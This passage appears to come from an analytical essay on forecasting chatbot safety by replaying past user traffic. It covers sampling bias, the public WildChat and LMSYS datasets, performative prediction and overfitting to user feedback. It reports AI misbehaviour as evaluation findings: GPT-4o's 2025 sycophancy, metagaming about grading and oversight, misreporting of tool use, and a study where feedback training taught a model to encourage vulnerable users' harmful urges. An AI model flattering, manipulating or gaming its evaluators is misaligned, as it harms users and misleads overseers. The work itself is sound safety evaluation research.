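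The sample also lacks people who haven't started using the product. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months in 2024. Individual users barely changed their habits, but the user population changed about three times as much because newcomers differed from people who had joined earlier. A developer therefore can't assume that new users will behave like current ones, even if current users are consistent. The study looked at tasks and writing style, not harm, so it doesn't show whether newcomers encounter more or fewer failures.

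Even among current users, a random sample of conversations overrepresents frequent users. Frequent Copilot users, for example, held more conversations a day than occasional ones and used the chatbot for more complex and professional tasks. A failure that mostly affects people on their first day will therefore carry little weight in the estimate.

### Reweighting and its limits

If a group is present in the sample but too small, the developer can weight it by its true size, as in stratified sampling. Suppose 60% of all use is ordinary chat and 40% is coding help, but the sample is 90% chat and 10% coding. The graders find 5 bad replies per 100,000 in chat and 20 in coding. The raw average is

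0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.5 per 100,000

Replacing the sample's shares with the true ones gives

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11 per 100,000

Each coding conversation now counts four times as much as before, because 40% is four times 10%.

Hicke and Tomlinson's study shows how much reweighting a sample can change the results. GPT-4o-mini judged whether users had completed their tasks, and two people checked a sample of its labels that deliberately overrepresented the rarer ones. The first person agreed with the model on 52% of the sample, and the second on 39%. After reweighting to match how often each label really occurred, estimated agreement was 72% for the first person and 81% for the second, reversing their order.

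This calculation requires some examples of every label. If the sample contains no coding conversations, the weight for coding is 40% divided by zero, and there is no coding rate to multiply by it. OpenAI's ChatGPT sample has this problem with API customers and with users who opted out. A developer could give extra weight to sampled users who resemble the missing ones in language, country or length of conversation. That works only if the two groups are also alike in everything else that affects the harm. People who opt out because they discuss sensitive matters differ from the sampled users in what they discuss, which affects the harm.

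The developer can still calculate how different the missing group would have to be to change a decision. For the true harm rate to be twice the estimate, the missing group's rate must be k = 1 + 1/e times that of the rest, where e is the share of use that is missing. If 30% of use is missing, k is 4.3. If 70% is missing, k is 2.4. Someone who knows the product can judge whether such a difference is plausible, but a small sample from the missing group would be much better evidence. The developer would learn more about business customers from even 10,000 conversations with those who agreed to take part than from another million with everyone else.

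### Conversations that users report

Some test sets consist of conversations that users selected themselves, for example by clicking a thumbs-down button. A bad reply enters such a set only if the user notices the problem and reports it, which favours obvious errors. If users report one in 200 wrong opening times but only one in 5,000 invented legal citations, a model that makes both mistakes equally often will generate 25 times as many reports about opening times. Reports can also increase because the developer made the button larger.

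OpenAI warns that error rates on its set of user-flagged factual errors should be much higher than in ordinary use, so they aren't estimates of how often ChatGPT gets facts wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors on this set than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged error significantly less often. GPT-6 Astra then made substantially fewer errors than Sol, with an especially large improvement at the fastest settings.

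Using flagged conversations can also bias comparisons between models. In a flagged conversation, an earlier model gave a wrong answer, partly because the question was hard and partly by chance, since its answers vary between attempts. The same model will tend to do better on a second try because the bad luck usually doesn't repeat, so a fair comparison needs new answers from both the old and new models. The old model is still at a disadvantage if its own users supplied the cases, because the set then favours questions that were especially hard for it. OpenAI describes the source only as users of its prior models. This disadvantage is probably too small to explain the gap between Sol and Astra, but it might explain Sol's slight advantage over GPT-5.5.

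Anthropic has also tested its models on conversations that users shared as feedback. These can include long, difficult exchanges that a random sample would rarely contain, so they are useful for studying how a model handles a crisis. They can't show how often a model handles one badly, because a distressed user who closes the window leaves no feedback.

### Two public collections

Researchers outside the labs can't sample ChatGPT's traffic, so many use conversations that people agreed to make public. The best-known datasets are WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Both contain about a million conversations from roughly 200,000 IP addresses, collected on websites that didn't require visitors to create an account.

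For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through two chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and demos. Visitors had to accept a data agreement and then confirm that the researchers could publish their conversations. About 22% of the traffic came from the United States, 16% from Russia and 10% from China, and roughly half of the messages were in English. The sample has no GPT-4 traffic from July to October 2023 because the researchers had suspended that chatbot to save money.

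Zhao and colleagues thought that most visitors probably worked in or around IT and that Reddit posts had brought in others, and they suggested that this might lead to many coding questions. Yet in a sample of the English conversations, only 6.7% of requests were for coding, while 62% were for creative writing. Knowing who the users are evidently isn't enough to predict what they will ask. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring chat logs, shows that WildChat also has a distinct cluster of requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

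WildChat's anonymity may have attracted people with requests they wouldn't make under their own names. At least one of two toxicity filters flagged 10.5% of user messages, but both flagged only 3.7%. A few people can also have a large effect on the sample. Just 211 users sent one jailbreak for writing explicit stories 3,903 times, an average of about 18 times each.

LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website that university researchers ran between April and August 2023. Visitors could talk to one model or compare two side by side, and they agreed to the release of their conversations by accepting the terms of use. The researchers published a ranking of the models to keep people interested. Zheng and colleagues say most visitors were hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models. Some prompts follow the same template so closely that scripts may have submitted them. *How User-AI Mistreatment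 Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the conversations as evaluation sessions and finds that adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early in them.

LMSYS-Chat-1M is a questionable source for replay because many of its conversations come from people trying out a model's abilities. GPT-5.2 sometimes mistook live conversations of this kind for tests, and the candidate might reasonably conclude from them that someone was testing it.

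WildChat is closer to everyday use, but it differs greatly from a mainstream product. Hicke and Tomlinson compared Bing Copilot with WildChat-4.8M, an enlarged version of the collection. Simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of Copilot conversations over six months in 2024. In WildChat they fell from 32% to 17% over a longer period, while requests to generate text rose from 23% to 55%. WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's most active users. Before analysing the data, Hicke and Tomlinson removed 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total, because they came from 3,099 internet addresses that looked like shared networks or had unusually heavy use.

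Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat doesn't represent typical use of AI. The evidence that it differs greatly from Copilot traffic is strong, but Copilot isn't a neutral standard. It belonged to a search engine, which probably explains many of its users' lookups, and the study covered only its English-language interface. The enlarged WildChat also contains a large number of near-identical automated requests late in the period, so the researchers left out everything from September 2024 onwards. The original WildChat ended months before that.

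Researchers then filter the public data again to suit their own questions. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) starts from WildChat's English conversations but drops those that ended in an immediate refusal and those with adversarial or explicit labels. These exclusions make sense for studying how ordinary conversations go wrong, but an estimate of the rate of disallowed content based on the remaining conversations would leave out many of the people most likely to ask for it.

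### Testing WildChat against private traffic

OpenAI could check WildChat directly because it knew how often its models misbehaved in real use. In June 2026 it published the results in a paper by Williams and colleagues, which covers GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and in a blog post by Sheahan and Carroll, which also covers o3 and GPT-5. Some figures differ because the blog post includes more models.

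In the paper, rates forecast from WildChat were off by 2.44x on average, compared with 1.75x for recent private traffic. Using WildChat to predict which of two models would do better gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful when nothing better is available, but too unreliable to settle a close comparison between two models.

Some forecasts were much further off than the average. In the blog post, 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so if the forecast was 10 per 100,000, the real rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 110. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65 on the blog post's data. It reached 0.91 in the paper for forecasts from private traffic, though for a different set of models.

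According to the blog post, errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories tied to agentic work, such as lying about tools and promising to work in the background, than for the others. That is hard to reconcile with the post's average error of 3.6x across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. A perfect forecast has an error of 1x, so if 3.6x is a simple average, the six can't average more than about 4.5x. The figure of 37 must come from a different calculation, perhaps one dominated by a few extreme misses. Forecasts for these categories were also significantly worse in a separate statistical test, so the claim that they had larger errors is credible even if the factor of 37 isn't.

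WildChat's weakness comes from its many short, simple conversations, which give a model few chances to misreport the result of a long task. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. The real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, which has far fewer agentic conversations than Codex, so WildChat might do even worse at predicting how coding agents behave.

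### Ranking models from different labs

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies, giving 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four labs. GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without a list of categories. They then compared the ranking with published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for invented, high-stakes conversations. For the 11 models that appeared in both, the rankings had a correlation of 0.97, and the two methods put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order.

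This is surprising, because a greeting or a request for a short story seems to have little in common with an elaborate attempt to provoke deception. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. One is that ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also affects how a model acts when the stakes are high. The other is that Petri's overall score depends largely on ordinary failures, such as making things up or agreeing too readily, so both methods measure the same everyday quality. In that case the agreement is no evidence that WildChat can detect dangerous behaviour, and Petri's overall score may be less informative about such behaviour than it appears. They don't know which is right, but comparing WildChat's ranking with Petri's scores for individual behaviours, such as undermining oversight, would help to decide.

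The correlation may also have a simpler partial explanation, since both methods show models improving over time. Any two measures that improve with each generation will rank old and new models in much the same order. The correlation would be more convincing if it held among models released at about the same time.

The judge could also have favoured models from its own company. When Sheahan and Carroll used o3 as the judge instead, the order of the 15 models hardly changed, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. A judge from another lab would have been a better check. Sheahan and Carroll accept that the Petri results may give a fairer picture of OpenAI's competitors.

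### What outside evaluators can do

An outside group can now download WildChat, run its prompts through any model with a public API and get a rough idea of which everyday failures are common. It can test every company's models on the same prompts, which the companies can't do themselves using private traffic because they don't have access to one another's. With 100,000 replies, the group has a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that occurs at a rate of three per 100,000 replies.

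The sample usually lacks the model's full reasoning, but this seems to matter less than one might expect. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment categories rose from 2.5x to 3.1x, a difference that could be due to chance. The blog post's corresponding figures, for five models, are 3.6x and 4.0x. However, the error for one category, concealed uncertainty, roughly tripled. A grader needs some evidence that a model has doubts to tell whether it is hiding them.

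Other limits depend on what the labs provide. An evaluator forecasting a model's behaviour before release needs early access to it, and may also need access to the surrounding product. OpenAI's comparison ran the WildChat prompts through the same safety systems as live traffic, and a bare API might give different rates. Above all, only the lab can check a public forecast against what happened. Without that check, an outsider who finds a rate of 20 per 100,000 can't tell whether the true rate is 10 or 100.

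Labs could provide much of this without releasing any conversations. They could publish the rates they measure in live traffic, or run an outside group's grader on their own logs and return only the totals. Sheahan and Carroll want labs to validate newer public collections as OpenAI validated WildChat, especially collections of long tasks that use tools. Williams and colleagues encourage other companies to repeat the test on their own models, because WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT models and their conversations may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies' models.

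## Changes in use after launch

Even if a sample covers every user, a replay tests the candidate model on messages that people sent weeks or months before its release, so the forecast holds only if they keep sending similar ones. Use can change because the mix of requests shifts, outside events make the same request more or less risky, users respond to the new model, or a new ability creates uses with no past examples.

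### The mix of requests and the state of the world

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's traffic is a risky use with 200 harmful replies per 100,000, and the rest has 10 per 100,000. The overall rate is

0.02 × 200 + 0.98 × 10 = 13.8 per 100,000

If the risky use grows to 4% of traffic, the rate becomes

0.04 × 200 + 0.96 × 10 = 17.6 per 100,000

The rate has risen by more than a quarter, although the model answers every request as before. A shift in the mix of uses can also hide an improvement. If a new model halves the harm in the risky use while that use doubles, the overall rate is 13.6, almost the same as before. Replaying the old traffic with the new model would have forecast 11.8, and the developer might blame the simulation for the difference.

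A developer who knows each use's new share of traffic can reweight the old sample to match. Before launch, the developer has to guess the shares, but can calculate how far they would have to shift to change the overall rate by a given amount. In this example, the risky use would have to reach about 9% of traffic to double the rate.

Reweighting doesn't help when the requests stay the same and the world changes. A reply that recommends a child's car seat can be good advice in May and dangerous in June if the manufacturer recalls the seat in between. A grader that has no information about the recall will pass the reply in both the replay and the live traffic, so the forecast will look accurate. The risk can also fall. An explanation of how to exploit a software flaw does less damage once most people have installed the fix.

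### How users respond to a new model

People also change what they write when a model changes. Jahani, Manning and colleagues measured this with image generators in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024). In December 2023, they showed each participant a target picture and asked them to make at least ten attempts to reproduce it with a prompt. They randomly assigned participants to DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote each prompt. Participants didn't know which one they had. The researchers analyzed 18,560 prompts from 1,893 people and scored each prompt by how closely ten images made from it resembled the target.

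People with DALL-E 3 came closer to the target than people with DALL-E 2. To find out why, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, which is a replay in all but name. If Q(model, prompts) is the average similarity, the total gain splits into two parts:

effect of the model = Q(new, old prompts) − Q(old, old prompts)

effect of the users = Q(new, new prompts) − Q(new, old prompts)

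The model accounted for 51% of the gain and the users' new prompts for the other 49%, so a developer who relied on the replay would have seen only about half of the improvement. Users adapted in less than half an hour, without needing an announcement, by trying things and keeping what worked. GPT-4's rewriting of the prompts did not reproduce this adaptation and erased 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage. This is some reason to doubt that a developer could use one language model to imitate how people will adapt to another model, although GPT-4 was asked to improve the prompts, not to imitate users.

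The experiment probably overstates how much everyday chatbot users adapt. Participants worked repeatedly on a single picture, with a bonus for the best results, and DALL-E 3 was a large improvement over the earlier model. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Bing Copilot users barely changed their habits over several months of ordinary use. The image study also measured quality, not harm. Users who learn to get more from a model may get more harmful material or fewer useless answers, so a safety forecast could err in either direction.

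### The old model's replies

Another problem with replay, which single-question tests don't have, is that the candidate writes only the last reply. The prefix contains the old model's replies and the user's reactions to them.

Suppose a tenant asks for a letter to a landlord, and the old model writes a timid one. The tenant replies "firmer, please", gets another timid letter, and then sends an angry message. A candidate model that writes firm letters would have satisfied the tenant at once, but in a replay of the old conversation it has to answer the angry message. Over many such conversations, replay may test the candidate on more hostile exchanges than the candidate would produce in live use.

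Replay can also underestimate harms that build up over a conversation, such as a chatbot encouraging a lonely user to depend on it. If the old model kept a sensible distance for nine replies, the candidate writes only the tenth. In live use it would write all ten, and each could increase the user's dependence. The emotional reliance forecast for GPT-5.4 is consistent with this. The replay gave a rate of 10.6 per 100,000, slightly below GPT-5.2's live rate of 12.6, but GPT-5.4's live rate was 32.1.

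This isn't proof, though, because faults in the simulation may have contributed. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful gain from simulating more turns, but they don't say whether those experiments covered slow-building harms in particular. An average over 20 categories could easily hide an improvement in one or two.

### Forecasts that alter what they forecast

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a theory of cases where using a model changes the data it is later applied to. In its example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. A related 2020 paper, *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures,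 which slow the spread.

The central device is a map D from models to data. For a chatbot, D(X) is the traffic that results from releasing model X, and D(Y) is the traffic that results from releasing Y. Perdomo and colleagues define two quantities:

performative risk of X = average loss of X on D(X)

decoupled performative risk = average loss of X on D(Y)

If the loss is 1 for a reply that the grader flags and 0 otherwise, the performative risk is r(X), the rate of flagged replies after release. The decoupled risk is r(X→Y), the rate that an ideal replay would measure. In this theory, replay leaves out exactly the difference between the traffic that Y attracted and the traffic that X will attract.

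The framework from Perdomo and colleagues covers only part of the problem. It assumes that releasing the same model twice would produce the same data, so its data distribution, D, can't account for seasons, elections or product recalls. Traffic to a real chatbot depends on the date as well as on the model.

A replay forecast, like a disease forecast, can also prompt action that makes it wrong. OpenAI reports using findings from its simulations to inform safeguards and release decisions. Suppose a developer uses a replay to forecast 40 harmful replies per 100,000, then adds a safeguard, and the live rate is 15 per 100,000. The forecast was useful, but it looks wrong by a factor of 2.7. To check the method fairly, the developer has to repeat the replay with the safeguard in place and record that forecast instead.

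Performativity also makes improvements harder to interpret. The review *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning, in which a model fits the data better, from steering, in which it changes the data. A chatbot's harm rate can fall because it answers risky requests more safely, or because it refuses so often that the people who send them leave. A developer can't tell which has happened from the live harm rate alone.

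### How much of the error came from changed traffic

Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. The ratio of forecast to outcome then splits exactly into a factor for the old model's prefixes and a factor for the imperfect replay environment:

r(X→Y) / r(X) = [r(X→Y) / r(X→X)] × [r(X→X) / r(X)]

If one factor is too high and the other too low, they partly cancel, so an accurate forecast can conceal two errors.

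For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5x, compared with the 21x error for calculator hacking, so old prefixes can't fully explain the threefold error on emotional reliance. OpenAI calls this good news because it expects fixing a simulation to be easier than predicting how people will behave.

The forecasts for GPT-5.2 are less encouraging. For each launch, Williams and colleagues list simulated rates for the candidate and the model before it. The older model's rate appears to come from its own traffic. If so, the figures published for the GPT-5.4 launch show what GPT-5.2 did on its own prefixes, and the errors in its forecasts can be split in the same way. The table gives rates for four of the nine categories of disallowed content, in flagged replies per 100,000.

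| GPT-5.2 | Replay on GPT-5.1's prefixes (the forecast) | Replay on its own prefixes | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 37.8 | 100.3 | 88.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 6.2 | 26.2 | 24.9 |
| Hate | 27.6 | 14.3 | 17.8 |
| Harassment | 29.2 | 37.6 | 56.0 |

When GPT-5.2 was replayed on prefixes from its own traffic, its rates of sexual content and violent wrongdoing were within about 15% of the live rates. On prefixes from GPT-5.1's traffic, they were too low by factors of 2.3 and 4, respectively. Sexual content was the only large change whose direction replay got wrong, and the difference in traffic seems to have caused the error. The change of prefixes mattered more than flaws in the simulation in seven of the nine categories, with harassment one of the two exceptions.

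So the 2.5x limit describes one launch and may not hold for others. Differences between the categories may explain part of the contrast. The worst errors for GPT-5.4 included calculator hacking, which depends on a tool, while sexual or hateful text needs no tools and should be easier to simulate.

These figures could reflect users asking GPT-5.2 for more sexual content than they asked GPT-5.1 for, or they could reflect the earlier replies in GPT-5.2's prefixes. A model that has already written part of an explicit story will tend to continue it. A developer could separate the two explanations by comparing only conversations cut off after the first user message, since those contain no earlier replies. If the gap remained, the users' requests must have changed.

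### Variation from week to week

Traffic also changes while a single model is in use. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates of misbehaviour for the GPT-5 series and found that, for the median category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. The reverse was true above the 75th percentile, so the largest changes tended to come with a new model. They excluded GPT-5.4, because its data covered too little of its time in use, and weeks with less than half the usual number of conversations.

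Some of the weekly variation comes from changes to the product, because OpenAI updated the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) and made other adjustments while each model was in use. The variation is therefore not enough to conclude that users' habits matter more than the choice of model. A developer could isolate the users' contribution by running one fixed model, with one fixed system prompt, on prefixes from each week.

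Chance also adds to the variation. If the weekly rates come from the study's main samples, GPT-5.2 contributed roughly 27,000 conversations a week. A category with a true rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear once or twice in a typical week, and a chance rise from one case to three would triple its measured rate. Chance explains much less of the variation in common categories such as fabricated facts, which have dozens of cases a week.

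Agent traffic can also shift quickly. In September 2026, only about two months after releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra. It found more metagaming (reasoning about grading and oversight) than in its earlier measurement for GPT-5.6, and it attributes the rise to a change in the conversations.

### A jump in abilities

All these comparisons involve modest upgrades to a familiar product. Williams and colleagues say that their results are not evidence of robustness to a large jump in what a model can do.

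The theory of performative prediction helps explain why. To prove results about how data change in response to a model, Perdomo and colleagues have to limit that change, so they assume that the distance between D(X) and D(Y) is at most a constant ε times the distance between the models' parameters. This means that similar models receive similar data. Even if that held across the GPT-5 series, it would show only that small model changes produced small shifts in the data there. A developer couldn't use it to estimate the effect of a much larger change.

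New products can completely break the assumption that future use will resemble past use. Less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an appendix about dots, always-on agents that run on Astra, to the model's system card. The underlying model is the same, but people will probably use an always-on agent very differently from a chat window, and past chats don't show which tasks they will leave it to do overnight.

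Long tasks have already caused this kind of trouble. In an account of safety for long-running models, OpenAI says it paused the internal deployment of a new model after several incidents. It then built tests from the failures it had seen, and reports that doing better on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. It also concluded that evaluations should match real tasks in length as well as in kind. A developer can replay long tasks only once it has some to sample, and by then people are already using the model for them. A small, closely watched release is therefore more valuable for a new ability than for a routine upgrade.

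### When users adapt on purpose

Content moderators face people who change their behaviour to get past a rule. This problem is known as strategic classification, and Perdomo and colleagues treat it as a special case of their theory. A recent survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), includes adversarial attacks under the same heading.

Suppose a platform receives 1,000 spam posts a day, and 800 contain one of a few known phrases. A filter that blocks those phrases removes 800 of the 1,000 in a test on last month's posts, so the platform forecasts an 80% fall in spam. After launch, the spammers reword 600 of the 800. The filter now removes only 200, and the real fall is 20%. If the platform measured spam by counting the known phrases, it would wrongly conclude that spam had nearly disappeared.

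Having people review random samples, as YouTube does, gives some protection because a reviewer may recognise spam in any wording. But reviewers can miss coded language too, and then the measured rate falls while the harm continues.

The size of this effect on large platforms is hard to establish from their prevalence reports. Meta has attributed recent changes in its rates to better enforcement, world events and new labelling practices, and a rate affected by all of these can't show how many people reworded their posts after a crackdown. Moderation gives AI developers good reason to expect users to adapt, but these reports don't give a number to use in a forecast.

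A replay of WildChat could go wrong in the same way, because a small group of its users sent one jailbreak thousands of times. If a candidate model resists that wording, the replay would show thousands of potential failures as solved. In live use, at least some of those users would try other wordings, and once one of them found one that worked, the others could copy it.

Tests with a fixed set of attacks have the same weakness. In the Astra system card, OpenAI notes that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol score lower on its static jailbreak prompts partly because attackers designed those prompts to defeat earlier models. OpenAI therefore also runs attackers that adapt to the model's answers over several turns, and it counts a model as safe only if the model withstands every attempt. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%.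 In a replay, the candidate replies only once to each prefix, so the replay can't measure how well the candidate resists someone who keeps trying.

### Keeping forecasts up to date

The easiest remedy is to sample from the most recent traffic. Williams and colleagues drew prefixes from the whole period when the previous model was in use, hoping that a long window would even out seasonal effects. After studying the weekly rates, they think the latest weeks might have worked better.

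A shorter window makes estimates less precise unless the developer draws more conversations from it. The GPT-5.2 sample had about 200,000 conversations over seven and a half weeks. A failure with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about 20 times in the whole sample, for a chance error of 22%, but only about 5 times in the last two weeks, for an error of more than 40%. A large product has plenty of recent conversations, so the practical limit is the cost of replaying and grading them. Even the most recent conversations from before a launch can't show changes in use that the launch itself causes.

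To detect changes in use after launch, the developer has to keep sampling. If a failure has a forecast rate of 10 per 100,000, for example, the developer could grade 100,000 live replies a week and raise an alarm at 20 cases. If the forecast is right, the chance of a false alarm in any week is about 0.3%. With 20 categories at this rate, there would be about one false alarm every three months. If the true rate has doubled, the alarm will go off in about half of all weeks, so the developer will probably notice within two or three weeks. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4 only once, in the second and third weeks after launch, which was enough to test the forecast but not to follow later changes.

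A developer that repeats these checks also learns how far to trust its next forecast, especially if it publishes each forecast before seeing the outcome. In the GPT-5 results, replay underestimated harassment at all three launches, by factors of 1.8, 1.9 and 1.7. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 per 100,000 by the average of the first two factors would have given about 68, closer to the live rate of 63.4.

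The same correction would have made the GPT-5.4 forecast for violent wrongdoing much less accurate. Replay had underestimated the rate by factors of 1.4 and 4 at the two earlier launches, but its GPT-5.4 forecast matched the live rate of 15.9 exactly. The correction would have raised that forecast to about 43. Two launches are too few to distinguish a steady bias from chance. Past errors also become less useful for correcting forecasts whenever the developer rebuilds the simulation, as OpenAI did before GPT-5.6, because the new software may not have the same bias.

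## Overfitting to past users

Besides checking forecasts, a developer can use the conversations it collects after a launch to see where the model fails and what users like, so it will want to train the next model on them. If it also uses them to test that model and decide whether to release it, a good result may show only that the new model handles past traffic well.

### Fitting the conversations and fitting the people

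Overfitting means a model does better on the data its developers worked with than on other data. With deployment traffic, a model can overfit to the conversations in a test, so that it handles them better than other conversations from the same people. It can also overfit to the users who supplied the data, so that it suits their habits, languages and tastes and serves other people worse.

Suppose a new model gives bad replies in 5 of every 1,000 test conversations. The rate is 8 per 1,000 in fresh conversations from the same users and 20 per 1,000 among people who join after launch. The gap between 5 and 8 is overfitting to conversations. The gap between 8 and 20 may be overfitting to users, but newcomers may also ask for things that are harder for any model. The developer can check by running a model it never tuned on this traffic. If that model's rate is 7 per 1,000 higher for newcomers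 than for existing users, tuning probably explains only about 5 of the new model's 12 additional bad replies per 1,000. A fresh sample from current users would show only the overfitting to conversations.

The simplest way to overfit to conversations is to train on them. This can happen by accident because many people send the same message or paste the same template, so one copy may end up in the training data and another in the test set.

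Choosing among versions has a similar effect even if no test conversation reaches the training data. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a model, all with a true rate of 10 bad replies per 100,000, and replays each on 100,000 conversations. If chance affects each version separately, the lowest count will typically be about 5. The team releases that version and forecasts about half its true rate. The effect is largest for rare harms. The team can correct for it by replaying the chosen version on a new sample and publishing only that result.

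Overfitting to past users usually comes from feedback. Users give some responses a thumbs-up, and the developer trains the next model to get more of these ratings, then tests whether similar users prefer it. People missing from the traffic, such as those who never tried the product, have no influence at any stage.

### Tests made from old failures

OpenAI introduced its main hard-case set, Production Benchmarks, with ChatGPT agent because its standard test of disallowed content no longer showed small changes in safety. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that recent models scored almost perfectly on the standard test, and that it planned to stop publishing that test and rely on the harder set.

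The new set overrepresents failures by design, and OpenAI runs it on the model alone, without the additional safeguards of the live product.

Test sets built from failures are prone to regression to the mean. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing any given prompt each time it is run. A developer runs 10,000 prompts and collects the 1,000 failures. The model's score on that set is zero by construction. If the developer runs the unchanged model on the set again, it will score about 90%.

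Real prompts differ in difficulty, so the effect is usually smaller. Suppose a model fails 1,000 prompts 90% of the time and another 99,000 prompts 1% of the time. One run produces about 900 failures from the first group and 990 from the second, for a hard-case set of 1,890. On a second run, the unchanged model fails about 820 of these, or 43%.

As with user-flagged errors, a fair comparison requires a fresh run of the old model, and OpenAI's system cards list comparison scores for the latest versions of earlier models. But a fresh run doesn't remove all of the bias. A new model that failed just as often overall, but on a different set of stubborn prompts, would fail only about 36 of the 1,890. It would look more than 20 times better than the old model, although users would see as many failures as before.

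A developer could keep only the prompts that fail twice in a row. The unchanged model would then fail 89% of them on the next run, so the set would be much more stable. However, scattered failures would make up only about 1% of the set, though they were 52% of the failures users saw. A team working to improve its score would have almost no reason to fix them.

The published figures for the GPT-5 series show that hard-case scores and live rates can diverge. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, failures on the hard cases fell in four of the nine categories that Williams and colleagues compared.

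| Category | Hard cases failed, GPT-5 | Hard cases failed, GPT-5.4 | Live rate per 100,000, GPT-5 | Live rate per 100,000, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.7% | 5.7% | 11.4 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 24.1% | 21.0% | 32.0 | 63.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.1% | 1.3% | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4% | 0.0% | 31.0 | 11.4 |

In two categories the live rate also fell. For hate, failures on the hard cases halved while the live rate more than tripled. This could happen if OpenAI had fixed the old failures while new ones appeared elsewhere, but also if users had sent GPT-5.4 more provocative messages. Replaying one fresh random sample through both models would distinguish the two explanations.

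### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of overfitting to users is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

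The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In reinforcement learning, a reward signal scores a model's replies, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the high-scoring ones. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

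Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they weren't explicitly testing for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company trusted the offline and A/B results over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

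The A/B test was a poor check on the training because both relied on users' immediate approval. If people tend to click thumbs-up on flattery, a model trained on those clicks will flatter more, and a new group of users will tend to approve of it too. A larger A/B test would have made OpenAI more confident without correcting this bias. A replay might not have helped either, because it measures only what its graders look for, unless someone auditing the results notices something new.

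By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI had monitored the model for two days and could see the problem clearly. It changed the system prompt that night and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block launches over problems such as deception or personality, even if the A/B results were good. It also planned an early test phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

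In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might reduce flattery that users tire of, but it wouldn't help people who remain satisfied while a chatbot encourages a bad decision. OpenAI also concedes that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users, which limits any method that averages their approval.

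Feedback training probably isn't the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting evidence on whether models are already sycophantic after pretraining, before any feedback. One early study found that they were, but the result did not replicate on OpenAI's base models. The paper also cites the ELEPHANT study, in which 11 models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. That study also found that preference datasets reward such behaviour. OpenAI says only that user feedback likely amplified the shift in GPT-4o.

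### Training on what users like

Experiments show more directly what user feedback can teach a model. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who both later worked on OpenAI's replay study, and their colleagues trained small models, mainly Llama-3-8B, on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs, and some rewarded it for encouraging those urges.

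When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the other 98% sensible advice. Standard sycophancy and toxicity tests showed no difference between this model and the original, because they contained nothing that would trigger the behaviour.

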